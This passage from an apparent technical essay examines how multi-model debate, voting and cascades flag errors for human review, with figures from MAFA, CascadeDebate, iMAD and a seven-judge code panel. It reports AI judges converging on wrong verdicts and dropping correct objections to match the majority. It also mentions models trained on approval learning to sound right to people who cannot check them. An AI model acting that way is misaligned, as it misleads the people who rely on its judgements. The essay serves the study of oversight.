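| 2% | 310 | 16 | 5% | 4 | 0.5% |

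When 9% of the items are wrong, experts skip about two-thirds of the items and review almost five for each error they find. At 2%, they review 19 per error. The number of reviews hardly falls as the error rate drops, because nearly all of them are of correct answers that were flagged by mistake.

The assumed 30% false-flag rate also favors debate. If the average rise applies here, the single model falsely flagged only 1% of correct answers. Had it flagged 10%, debate would flag 39% of correct answers and send 429 items to review.

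Even with the generous figure, debate may not be the best use of the extra reviews. The single model, which detects 23% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct items, would flag 30 items and find 21 errors. Debate would flag 317 more items and find 53 more errors, or one for every six extra reviews. Reviewing 317 of the remaining items at random would find about 23 errors, so debate does better than chance. But a single model told to flag anything doubtful would also catch more errors, and Scale AI did not compare the two methods at the same escalation rate.

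Even far fewer false flags can overload reviewers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety judge at Meta that caught 76% of violations and falsely flagged 15% of acceptable outputs. Violations made up 8.3% of the 1,000 outputs, and only 32% of the judge's flags were correct. A second judge caught 57% of violations and falsely flagged 8% of acceptable outputs. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because it has the higher balanced accuracy, which suits comparing how often different models misbehave. In triage, the first judge would require 80 more reviews than the second to catch 16 more violations, or five extra reviews for each additional violation.

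Academic conferences have the same problem with citations invented by language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic checkers and calculated what their precision would be if 2% of citations were invented. Even for the best independent checker, only about 16% of flags would be correct. It wrongly flagged just 5% of valid citations but missed more than half of the invented ones.

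When Kim and colleagues let models search databases, the models caught more invented citations but also wrongly flagged more real ones. They tended to flag a citation as soon as one database lacked it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-flag rate more than tripled. Debate may have a similar effect, since a second solver and a round of argument give the judge more reasons to doubt a correct answer.

A two-stage check did better. A rule-based program handled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain citations to a language model. With Sonnet as the second stage, the check caught 99% of invented citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the test.

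By June 2026, Scale AI's quality system had moved closer to triage. The company's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that check every annotation and experts who review "edge cases". Multi-agent debate is now one option for complex tasks, while a single model handles simpler ones. The company reports that AI laboratories accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because customers can accept data with errors they haven't noticed.

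### JPMorgan's agents vote without arguing

JPMorgan's system, MAFA, labels short customer messages such as "cash back" or "cant access" with the customer's intent or a matching help question. Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem presented it in *MAFA* at the AAAI conference in 2026. One agent first expands the message into a fuller query. Four more then propose labels separately, using different search methods and sets of examples. A judge reads the proposed labels, along with the agents' scores and reasons, and produces a final ranking. Agents with a better record have more weight. No agent replies to another or defends an assigned side.

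On the bank's own test data, a single agent's first choice was right 69.9% of the time. Four agents without the query planner or judge reached 78.0%, and the full system reached 83.7%. All three setups used GPT-4o, and none used debate.

MAFA gives each label a confidence level based on the agents' agreement, their scores and past results:

| Confidence | Share of messages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
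| High | About 85% | Accepted automatically |
| Medium | About 10% | Accepted, but marked for periodic audit sampling |
| Low | About 5% | Sent to a person, with the system's suggestions |

The escalation rate is therefore about 5%, since the system accepts medium-confidence labels before anyone audits them.

Hegazy and colleagues put the savings at 5,187 hours a year. Five annotators used to spend 150 hours a week labelling about 13,000 messages, and the calculation is

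$$(150 - 7.5) \times 52 \times 0.7 \approx 5{,}187$$

The 7.5 hours match the time people would need to label 5% of the messages at the old pace. The factor of 0.7 allows for people reviewing 30% of the labels, which is hard to reconcile with an escalation rate of 5%. If people review only 5%, the formula gives 7,410 hours.

The paper also lists the old manual time as 11.1 seconds per message. At that rate, 13,000 messages a week would take about 40 hours, not 150, and the annual saving could be at most about 2,100 hours. The dates conflict too, since the paper says the system went live in May 2025 but labels its table of business results January to October 2024. MAFA clearly saves a great deal of labelling, as it also cleared a backlog of more than a million messages, but the 5,000 hours are a rough estimate.

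### Agreement with annotators

MAFA agreed with human annotators 86% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another only 72% of the time. This suggests its labels are about as consistent as a person's. These agreement rates do not show how many wrong labels the system accepted.

If the 86% agreement rate covers all three confidence levels, people would disagree with 140 of every 1,000 labels. Only 50 of those 1,000 go to a person, so people would disagree with between 9.5% and 14.7% of the 950 accepted labels. The lower figure assumes that all 50 reviewed labels are among the disagreements, and the higher figure assumes that none are. The true share depends on how well low confidence predicts disagreement, and Hegazy and colleagues don't report the agreement rate at each confidence level.

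When MAFA and an annotator disagree, either could be wrong, or the message could fit two labels, since two annotators disagree with each other on more than a quarter of messages. Messages with more than one intent made up 27% of the errors that Hegazy and colleagues analysed. MAFA and an annotator can also agree on a wrong label, which the 86% agreement rate counts as a success. This could easily happen with messages that fit no label on the list, which made up 42% of the errors, because people and agents may both choose the nearest label. The agreement rate would also be too high if the annotators had seen MAFA's suggestion before choosing.

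A quality check can fall far short when nobody measures the errors it misses, as happened with an ordering assistant for coffee and food brands. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people read the assistant's test conversations in full. In one batch of 100, the readers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled orders, while the automatic quality gate flagged none. The model judge wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of another 220 conversations, but the gate did not use them. It failed a conversation only if the system crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

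MAFA's audit marks could be similarly ineffective if nobody follows them up. The larger gap is that they cover only medium-confidence labels, which leaves out the 85% of labels with high confidence. Two people could separately relabel a random 1,000 of these without seeing MAFA's label. This would take about 23 hours at the annotators' old pace, plus time for a specialist to settle disagreements.

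## Exam questions, where several models confer before a human is asked

MAFA sends a person the messages on which its agents are least confident. In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) do something similar with exam questions, but try larger models before asking a person. Their system is a cascade, a chain that starts with the cheapest model and passes a question on only when the current answer seems doubtful. They add groups of models to the chain and put a human at the end. They argue that the groups settle doubtful questions that would otherwise reach an expert, but their accuracy figures can't confirm this because the human's correct answers count toward the system's score.

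### Five stages and a vote

Chang and colleagues built one version from Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and another from Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. A question can pass through five stages:

1. The small model answers.
2. Four copies of the small model answer, each with a different role.
3. The larger model answers.
4. Four copies of the larger model answer, again with different roles.
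5. A human answers.

The system accepts the first answer whose confidence reaches the threshold for its stage. The paper also describes a shortcut that sends very uncertain questions straight to the human, but the printed algorithm does not include it.

At the single-model stages, the system asks the model whether its own answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". At the group stages, confidence is the level of agreement:

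$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{copies that chose the most common answer}}{\text{all copies}}$$

A statistical model, fitted on 100 questions with known answers, then converts each score into an estimated chance of being correct. Agreement among four copies can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a small change in a group's threshold either does nothing or moves a whole block of questions to the next stage.

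For medical licensing questions, the four roles are a clinical reasoning expert, a specialist in evidence-based medicine, an "option eliminator" and a safety reviewer. The copies answer independently and the majority wins. No copy reads another's answer, so CascadeDebate involves no debate, despite its name. It tests the split vote, one of the simple flags that debate has to outperform. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a related technique with a plainer name.

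Leaving out the discussion between models may even help. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that, on two public sets of medical questions, models agreed more after conferring, but their agreement became a worse guide to which questions needed a human. Shu's code judges also became far more unanimous after debate but no more accurate.

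### Large gains, and two losses

The tests used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of five benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge cover school science, MMLU covers 57 subjects, MedQA comes from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. The ordinary cascade in the table has a small model, a larger model and a human, but no groups. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

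| Test | Llama: larger group alone | Llama: ordinary cascade | Llama: CascadeDebate | Qwen: larger group alone | Qwen: ordinary cascade | Qwen: CascadeDebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 91.00 | 93.90 | 95.33 | 94.33 | 96.20 | 92.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.67 | 84.30 | 92.89 | 84.44 | 89.80 | 85.78 |
| MMLU | 64.78 | 67.70 | 82.67 | 67.11 | 73.20 | 78.00 |
| MedQA | 64.00 | 68.20 | 86.44 | 41.44 | 52.70 | 75.22 |
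| MedMCQA | 55.33 | 64.70 | 76.33 | 46.67 | 58.70 | 69.89 |

With Llama, CascadeDebate beat the ordinary cascade on every test, including by 18 points on MedQA. With Qwen, it did worse than the ordinary cascade on both ARC tests. On ARC-Easy it also scored lower than the single larger Qwen model, which reached 93.44% without human help. The most likely reason is that CascadeDebate accepted wrong answers from the small models. It can do that at four points, compared with two in the ordinary cascade. Chang and colleagues list early acceptance of wrong answers as one of their system's limitations.

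The voting itself seems to add little. Four Llama copies beat one copy of the same size by 0.9 to 5.7 points. When Chang and colleagues fixed every threshold at 0.6, the full five-stage Llama system scored below the single larger Llama on all five tests. Learned thresholds raised its MedQA score from 59.7% to 86.4%. Changing the thresholds can raise accuracy by selecting better among the models' answers or by sending more questions to the human.

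### How often did the human answer?

The human in these experiments is always right. If the human answers a share *q* of the questions, and a share *a* of the automatic answers is correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q + (1-q)\,a \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{\text{accuracy} - a}{1 - a}$$

The results table gives accuracy but not *q*. A separate chart shows the share of questions that stopped at each stage, but the text gives only one of these figures, the 44.4% of ARC-Easy questions that ended at the first stage. The formula gives a range for the others.

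On MedQA, the group of larger Llamas gets 36% of the questions wrong when it answers alone, while CascadeDebate gets 13.56% wrong. Relative to the group's answers, the human removed about 62% of the errors, which is the flag recall. Any of the three escalation rates in the table would produce the published accuracy of 86.44%.

| Escalation rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Flag precision | Unflagged error rate |
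|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 82.5% | 100% | 17.5% |
| 32% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| 62% | 64% | 36% | 36% |

In the first row, the expert saw only questions the models would have got wrong. In the last row, the system did no better than picking questions at random. CascadeDebate could therefore have saved between 38% and 78% of the expert's work. In all three rows, 136 wrong answers per 1,000 questions got through.

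By the same reasoning, the ordinary cascade's escalation rate was between about 7% and 19%, so CascadeDebate probably asked the human more often than the ordinary cascade did. These ranges are rough because they ignore the small models. Counting the questions that a small model gets right and the larger ones get wrong would lower the human's share, while counting the small models' mistakes that are accepted would raise it.

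The reported costs also suggest that the early group stage settled few questions. On ARC-Easy, the Llama system cost 12.79 times as much per question as the small model alone. Since 44.4% of the questions stopped after one call to that model, the rest must have averaged about 22 times its cost. If cost rises in proportion to model size and all answers are about equally long, all four model stages together cost about 20 times as much as that single call (1 + 4 + 3 + 12). Most questions that left the first stage therefore seem to have reached the last group or the human.

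If the experts were right on only 90% of the questions they received, MedQA accuracy would fall to 83.2% at an escalation rate of 32%, and to 80.2% at 62%.

A study of triage should therefore report accuracy, escalation rate and unflagged error rate together. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) comes closer to this, because it reports the increase in declined questions alongside the reduction in errors. It tests cascades in which small models can decline a question without first passing it to a larger one. On average, this raised the share of declined questions by 4.1% and cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

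### What it costs to ask

CascadeDebate learns its thresholds from questions with known answers. After each batch, it adjusts them to reduce a loss that combines errors and costs:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - \text{expected accuracy}) + \lambda \times \text{expected cost}$$

Chang and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁷ and the penalty for a human answer to 10, so asking the human adds one millionth to the loss, while a wrong answer adds 1. Because the human is never wrong, the loss is lowest when the human answers nearly everything. The thresholds start at 0.6 and move in small steps, which may be why they did not reach that point after 1,000 questions.

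A human answer may even have a lower cost than a model answer in CascadeDebate. The paper does not give a unit for cost, but its settings match a formula from the work it extends, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025). That formula multiplies a model's size, in billions of parameters, by the sum of the tokens (word fragments) it reads and five times the tokens it writes. If CascadeDebate uses the same unit, a 100-token answer from the 1-billion-parameter Llama costs more than 500, at least 50 times as much as a human answer.

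Fanconi and van der Schaar set the penalty for referring a question to a human at 0.1, so a referral is worthwhile when the chance of error is above roughly 10%. They also warn that badly chosen penalties can lead a cascade to rely on a single model for everything. However, their published training loss, read literally, counts a referred question as wrong and then adds the referral penalty. A referral therefore adds 1.1 to the loss and a wrong answer adds 1, so the system should never refer. This may be a slip in the write-up, since their general formula counts only accepted wrong answers as errors.

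A team can set the weight on expert review from its own costs. If an expert needs five minutes per question at $100 an hour, each review costs about $8.33. If a missed error does $500 of damage, the weight should be about 0.017, the ratio of the two costs, and the system should ask an expert whenever the chance of error exceeds 1.7%. Some panels of model judges instead use thresholds chosen to guarantee a maximum error rate.

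Either approach needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the "yes or no" score on a cascade from a 1-billion to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. When the small model rated its own answers, using the score to choose which questions to pass on gave no better value than choosing at random. This was true on all four tests, including MedQA and MedMCQA. CascadeDebate uses the same kind of score in its first stage, which makes it more likely that its large medical gains came from the human.

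Learning from an expert's answers also leaves some mistakes undetected. Each of CascadeDebate's training records includes the correct answer, but a working system gets the correct answer only when a question reaches a human. Fanconi and van der Schaar's system learns only from those questions, so without a random audit it would never get data showing that it was accepting a certain kind of confident mistake.

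### Debating only some questions

A debate takes more computation than a vote, because each model has to read what the others wrote. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) limits that computation by predicting which questions are worth debating. One model answers, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in both positions. A small neural network then computes a score from 41 features of the question and response, such as hedging words, contrast words like "however", and sentence complexity. If the score is below 0.7, two debaters argue for up to five rounds in front of a judge. Otherwise the first answer stands.

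Fan and colleagues trained the network on one set of biomedical questions and one set of questions about images, then tested it on six other sets. On MedQA, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, iMAD averaged 1,300 tokens per question and got 82.0% right. Ordinary debate on every question averaged 4,034 tokens and got 81.9% right, so iMAD used 68% fewer tokens. The headline saving of 92% is relative to GroupDebate, a more elaborate method that used 16,832 tokens.

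Skipping a debate can also protect a correct answer. When Gemini debated every MedQA question, it corrected 11.9% of the answers but changed 6.6% from right to wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, iMAD scored 84.8% and full debate scored 76.4%, largely because iMAD skipped many debates that would have overturned a correct answer.

The same network would make a weak flag for expert review. Fan and colleagues publish enough detail to work out what happened to every 1,000 MedQA questions:

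| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debated | 54 | 81 |
| Not debated | 712 | 153 |

If an expert had reviewed the 135 debated questions instead, flag precision would have been 60%, but flag recall only 35%. The unflagged error rate would have been 17.7%. A perfect expert would have brought accuracy to 84.7% and produced 27 more correct answers than the debates did, one for every five reviews.

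iMAD misses so many errors partly by design. For 105 of the 153 wrong answers it left alone, a debate would also have ended in a wrong answer, so Fan and colleagues count skipping them as a good decision. That is sensible when the aim is to save tokens, but these are the questions that most need an expert. In a triage system, iMAD could decide which questions to debate, but the ones it skips would still need some other check.

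The token saving matters more when debates are long. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, iMAD saves less than 3 cents per MedQA question with Gemini, which is trivial compared with the cost of a few minutes of a doctor's time. With Qwen 3.0, the ordinary debate averaged 178,063 tokens, or about $1.78 per question. iMAD used 1,551 tokens, which cost less than 2 cents, and was slightly more accurate.

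A better model may save more expert time than either system. In Fan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5 nano answered 87.7% of MedQA questions correctly on its own. CascadeDebate's small Llama models reached 86.44% with help from a human who was always right, though the two studies may have used different questions.

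## Code correctness, where debate removes the disagreement

CascadeDebate counts votes from models that have not conferred. Most debate systems count votes after the models debate, when the disagreement that would have flagged an output for review may be gone. Shu measured how much of that disagreement remains. The items were computer programs, because running a program against a full set of tests shows whether it is correct without human labels.

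### Seven judges and 600 programs

The programs solve short exercises from two public collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Seven models of varied ability, including Claude Opus and GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the 600 solutions. Seven other models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged them without seeing any test results.

In a blind round, each judge marked each program correct or incorrect without seeing the others' verdicts. In each of the three debate rounds that followed, every judge saw the other six verdicts in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and then decided again. The majority verdict was the panel's decision.

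Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge gave an answer with no readable verdict. Only 291 of the 600 programs lasted through all the rounds, and they were the easier ones. The blind majority was right on 92.0% of the programs that survived the first round of debate and 70.8% of those that did not. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in that round. Removing it from the panel did not change the pattern described below.

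Unanimous votes rose from 115 of the 291 to 277 after one round of debate and 289 after three.

### How well a split vote predicted an error

The blind majority was wrong about 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and no judge dissented on any of them. Debate barely changed the number of errors, but dissent no longer distinguished them from correct decisions. A single round was nearly as damaging, leaving 14 split votes. Even if all 14 had been errors, flagging split votes would have missed eight of the 22.

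The table treats these signals as flags for expert review. The last two rows use all 600 programs, including the harder ones.

| Flag | Programs flagged | Wrong decisions caught | Flag precision | Unflagged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dissent in the blind vote (291 programs) | 176 | 16 of 24 | 9% | 7.0% |
| Any dissent after three rounds (same 291) | 2 | 0 of 22 | 0% | 7.6% |
| Four-to-three split in the blind vote (600) | 98 | 34 of 107 | 35% | 14.5% |
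| Unreadable answer in the first debate round (600) | 277 | 81 of 107 | 29% | 8.0% |

As Shu says, the first two rows show the loss of a signal that had marked two-thirds of the panel's errors, but the signal was weak. Dissent in the blind vote marked 16 of the 24 errors along with 160 correct decisions, and reviewing 176 programs at random would have caught 14 or 15 of the errors. On these easy programs, most of the disagreement that debate removed was over decisions the panel had got right.

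A four-to-three split is more informative than a lone dissenter, since the 98 programs with one included about twice as many errors as a random sample of that size would. Debate removed these splits too. The group of 291 had ten, of which two remained after one round of debate and none after the second.

The unreadable answers were also a good flag, and Shu suggests sending programs that repeatedly produce them to a person or a test suite. The flag takes no extra work to collect, but it depends so heavily on one judge's formatting that it could disappear when that judge is next updated.

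Shu found the same convergence in a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

### Why the judges converge

Shu found that when judges changed a verdict in the first round of debate, they moved toward the majority of their peers in 96.3% of cases. This looks like persuasion or conformity, so Shu repeated the round with parts of the debate removed. The table shows the results for 280 programs that had readable answers in every version.

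| What each judge saw before deciding again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind vote, for comparison | 43% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78% |
| The peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

Letting judges reconsider without seeing their peers' verdicts or reasons produced four-fifths of the convergence. Seeing the verdicts added most of the rest, and seeing the reasons added about four percentage points. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the judges' changes still went toward the majority.

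Judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. On the programs Shu used to compare real and random peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing those of its real peers, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The ranking of the seven judges was almost the same with random peers, so a team could use fake verdicts to find the most easily swayed models before choosing a panel.

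Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, also separated the effect of reconsidering an answer from the influence of peers. They gave five copies of GPT-4o difficult multiple-choice questions and examined those on which the copies disagreed. When a copy reconsidered alone, it changed its answer 37% of the time. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the copy saw what its peers had chosen. Across all questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both when the copies reconsidered alone and when they debated in full, but the debate used 57% more tokens.

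How often models changed their answers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depended on the instruction. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A pipeline that flags outputs when models disagree can therefore lose that disagreement without any debate, for instance if it asks each model to check its work before counting the votes.

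### Adding a vote from a test suite

A system that checks code can also run it. Shu tested whether running a fixed fifth of each program's test cases would correct the panel. A program that passed could still fail one of the other tests, but it could not pass just by being well written, which might be enough to fool a judge.

The check replaced one judge's vote, and Shu repeated this for each of the seven judges. Replacing one of seven votes can change the outcome only if the vote was four to three. The 291 programs allowed 2,037 possible replacements. Before debate, eight of these changed the decision, all for the better, but they involved only two programs. After any round of debate, no replacement changed a decision.

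By then, debate had corrected two of the panel's decisions. If these were on the same two programs, the check had nothing left to correct there. If not, the panel's wrong verdicts on those programs had become too one-sided for one vote to overturn.

The failure also depends on giving the check only one vote. Shu also tried letting the check overrule the panel. When it could overrule only narrow votes, it raised accuracy by 0.69 percentage points before debate, but no narrow votes remained after debate. When it could overrule any decision after debate, only one override in three was right and accuracy fell by 0.34 points. A team using such a check should run it on the programs with narrow blind votes, or treat a conflict between the tests and the panel as a separate reason to call an expert.

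### Three agents and one bug

Suppose three agents review a function that should return the median of a list but returns the wrong number, only for lists of even length. Agents A and B test it mentally on a list of five numbers and accept it. Agent C tries a list of four and notices the bug.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | 2–1 for "correct" | Flagged, and an expert finds the bug |
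| After debate | Correct | Correct | Correct | 3–0 for "correct" | Accepted without review |

The majority is wrong before and after debate, so debate has not changed the panel's accuracy. It has only removed the disagreement that would have prompted expert review. Much like agent C, one of Shu's judges caught a real bug, then withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

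*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcome in the second row wrong unanimity and defines its rate as the share of questions that end with all three agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The benchmark covered knowledge, moral judgement and safety, and each debate used three copies of the same model. In the control, the copies answered for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

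| Model | Wrong unanimity, working alone | Wrong unanimity, after debate | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 9.8% | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8% | 19.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | not given | not given | 3.6 |

After debate, the Qwen majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, including 9.8% where the wrong answer was unanimous. Flagging the questions where disagreement remained would therefore have caught about 9% of Qwen's errors and, by the same calculation, about 14% of Llama's. Accuracy after debate was only about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than in a vote before it.

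Batra and colleagues also estimate how many independent opinions the three agents amount to. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question, the effective number of voters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

Three agents count as three effective voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents disagreed at the start, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of working alone. By the end of the debate, the second and third votes added almost no evidence that an answer was right.

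Peers mattered far more in this experiment than in Shu's. Among groups that disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of working alone. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Shu's judges chose between two verdicts at temperature zero, where a model's answers vary little. Batra and colleagues' agents often had more options and ran at a temperature of 1, so they had more ways to keep disagreeing.

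Agents often settled on a new answer before writing any argument for it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. In 65% of cases, Qwen already gave the answer it would go on to defend, compared with 22% when it changed its answer while working alone. An expert who reads the transcript may therefore think the model reasoned its way to a new answer when it had chosen that answer before writing the reasoning.

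When debaters who had split two to one reached agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed debates on six sets of questions and found that wrong majorities stayed wrong about twice as often as they recovered. A correct minority lost in 13.5% of all debates and changed the result in 5.8%. On medical questions, however, more wrong majorities recovered than stayed wrong.

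### Debates that seem to preserve disagreement

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Across six set-ups, the models ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

Disagreement can disappear even when models keep most of their answers. Shu's judges kept 88% of their verdicts in the first round of debate, yet almost every split vote disappeared, because one or two changes are often enough to make a vote unanimous. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and disagree on six. If one model switches to the other's answer on each of the six, the pair keeps 194 of its 200 answers, or 97%, but no longer disagrees on anything. Qian's models also seem to have had little to disagree about,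 since they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they were answering when given no instruction on tone.

The questions had no correct answers, so Qian's study can't show whether the remaining disagreements would have marked errors. It does show that a flag should compare the models' answers and ignore how much disagreement they express, which depended mostly on the prompt. In two-model debates between different model families, 71% of replies expressed strong agreement when the instructions were friendly and 10% when they were hostile. In a further test, when Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other, the other model expressed some disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%, but changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the secret instruction.

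Debate can also create disagreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. When agents had to name the grounds for each claim, the share after debate was only 0.4% on both. So a team can't assume debate will always reduce the number of flags. These counts don't show whether the new disagreements occurred on wrong answers.

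### Debates that start from opposing sides

Disagreement also disappears in DREAM, the system for labelling search results, although DREAM appears to be a stronger counterexample because its debaters start on opposite sides and most of the labels they agree on are right. Ban and colleagues report that in the full labelling run, the debaters disagreed on 12,182 passages after the first round. After reading each other's reasoning in the second round, they agreed on 8,126 of those, or two-thirds.

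DREAM and Shu's panel therefore behave alike, but the two papers emphasise different measurements. Ban and colleagues report how often the agreed labels are right, while Shu reports whether the wrong ones can still be told apart from the right ones. In DREAM's test, roughly 94% of the accepted labels were right, but they included nearly four-fifths of the errors. After three rounds, about 92% of the unanimous decisions by Shu's panel were right, but they included all of its errors. Most items were easy to begin with, so the agreed labels can be mostly right and still include most of the errors.

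The opposing stances probably help in DREAM's first round, where the copies can agree only if at least one rejects its assigned side. That protection weakens in the second round, when each copy reads the other's case and has a reason to defer to it. DREAM's false-consensus rate of 4% to 5% doesn't cover these late agreements.

The figures for DREAM's 700-item test suggest that about a third of the late agreements are wrong. If so, sending them to people would raise the escalation rate from 3.5% to about 10% and find about one error for every three extra reviews. That is fewer errors per review than from checking only the disputes that last, about half of which were errors, but far more than from checking accepted labels at random.

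### Recording the first votes

A triage system should save each model's answer before any model sees another's or reconsiders its own. This needs no extra model calls in an open-ended debate, which begins with separate answers, but a system that assigns sides needs one extra call per model to get an answer without an assigned side.

A mathematical result also supports keeping the full record. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that an ideal judge who sees only the points on which debaters agree can't do better, on average, than one who sees everything they said. The judge does worse whenever the disagreements contain information about the right answer that the agreed points lack. If the system stores the first votes, it can use that information even when the debate ends in agreement.

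Disagreement in early votes can flag errors much better than it did on Shu's easy programs. Hao and colleagues' five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions (21%) before any exchange. If the accuracy reported for a single copy is typical of all five, those questions included about half of the majority's errors, and the majority was wrong on nearly 60% of them. A random sample of the same size would have caught 21% of the errors.

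More items usually have disagreement before the debate than after it, so a fair comparison of the two flags has to use the same number of expert reviews for both. If 50 items are still in dispute after the debate, the test should compare them with the 50 items whose first votes were closest, with ties broken at random.

Operators can also use the stored votes to decide where to look for errors that neither flag would catch. They can sort the items into those that were unanimous throughout, those that became unanimous during the debate and those still in dispute, then have experts check 200 from each group. If 10% of the items that became unanimous are wrong, the sample would put the error rate between about 6% and 14%. If the rate for this group is well above the rate for items that were unanimous throughout, the system should no longer accept these items automatically.

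## Factual claims, where the flag is one judge's confidence

Storing each model's first vote is useful when debaters choose their own answers. When they argue assigned sides before a single judge, only the judge's low confidence can flag an item for expert review. Two studies of factual claims measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy after a debate, and a third, on code and logic, examined when debate helps a weak model judge. None of them sent items to an expert, so the escalation rates and missed errors in this section are inferences from their published figures.

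### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a judge's confidence was from the truth. Let *p* be the confidence in a verdict and *o* be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared gap over *n* verdicts, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Take two verdicts, each given with 90% confidence:

- If the verdict is right, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
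- If the verdict is wrong, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

A judge who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. A judge who is right on a share *a* of the items and states exactly that share every time scores *a*(1 − *a*). This judge is perfectly calibrated but useless for triage, because giving every item the same confidence doesn't show which ones to check. Comparing real judges with this constant judge shows how much of a change in the Brier score comes from accuracy alone.

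### COVID-19 claims and people with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

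Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing reliable and misleading web sources. The judge could ask questions but could not read the sources, and afterward gave a final verdict and confidence. In the consultancy sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a side chosen at random. Michael and colleagues had designed consultancy as a worst case of training models on human approval, which can teach a model to sound right to people who can't check its answers.

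There were 448 sessions of each kind. The last two columns compare the judges with a constant judge of the same accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant judge's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

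Debate lowered the Brier score by 0.041. Higher accuracy alone would produce a little over half of that improvement, and the rest came from confidence that fitted the verdicts better. Consultancy hardly changed accuracy, so nearly all of its harm came from misplaced confidence. Even after debate, the judges would have scored better by reporting 70% confidence in every verdict.

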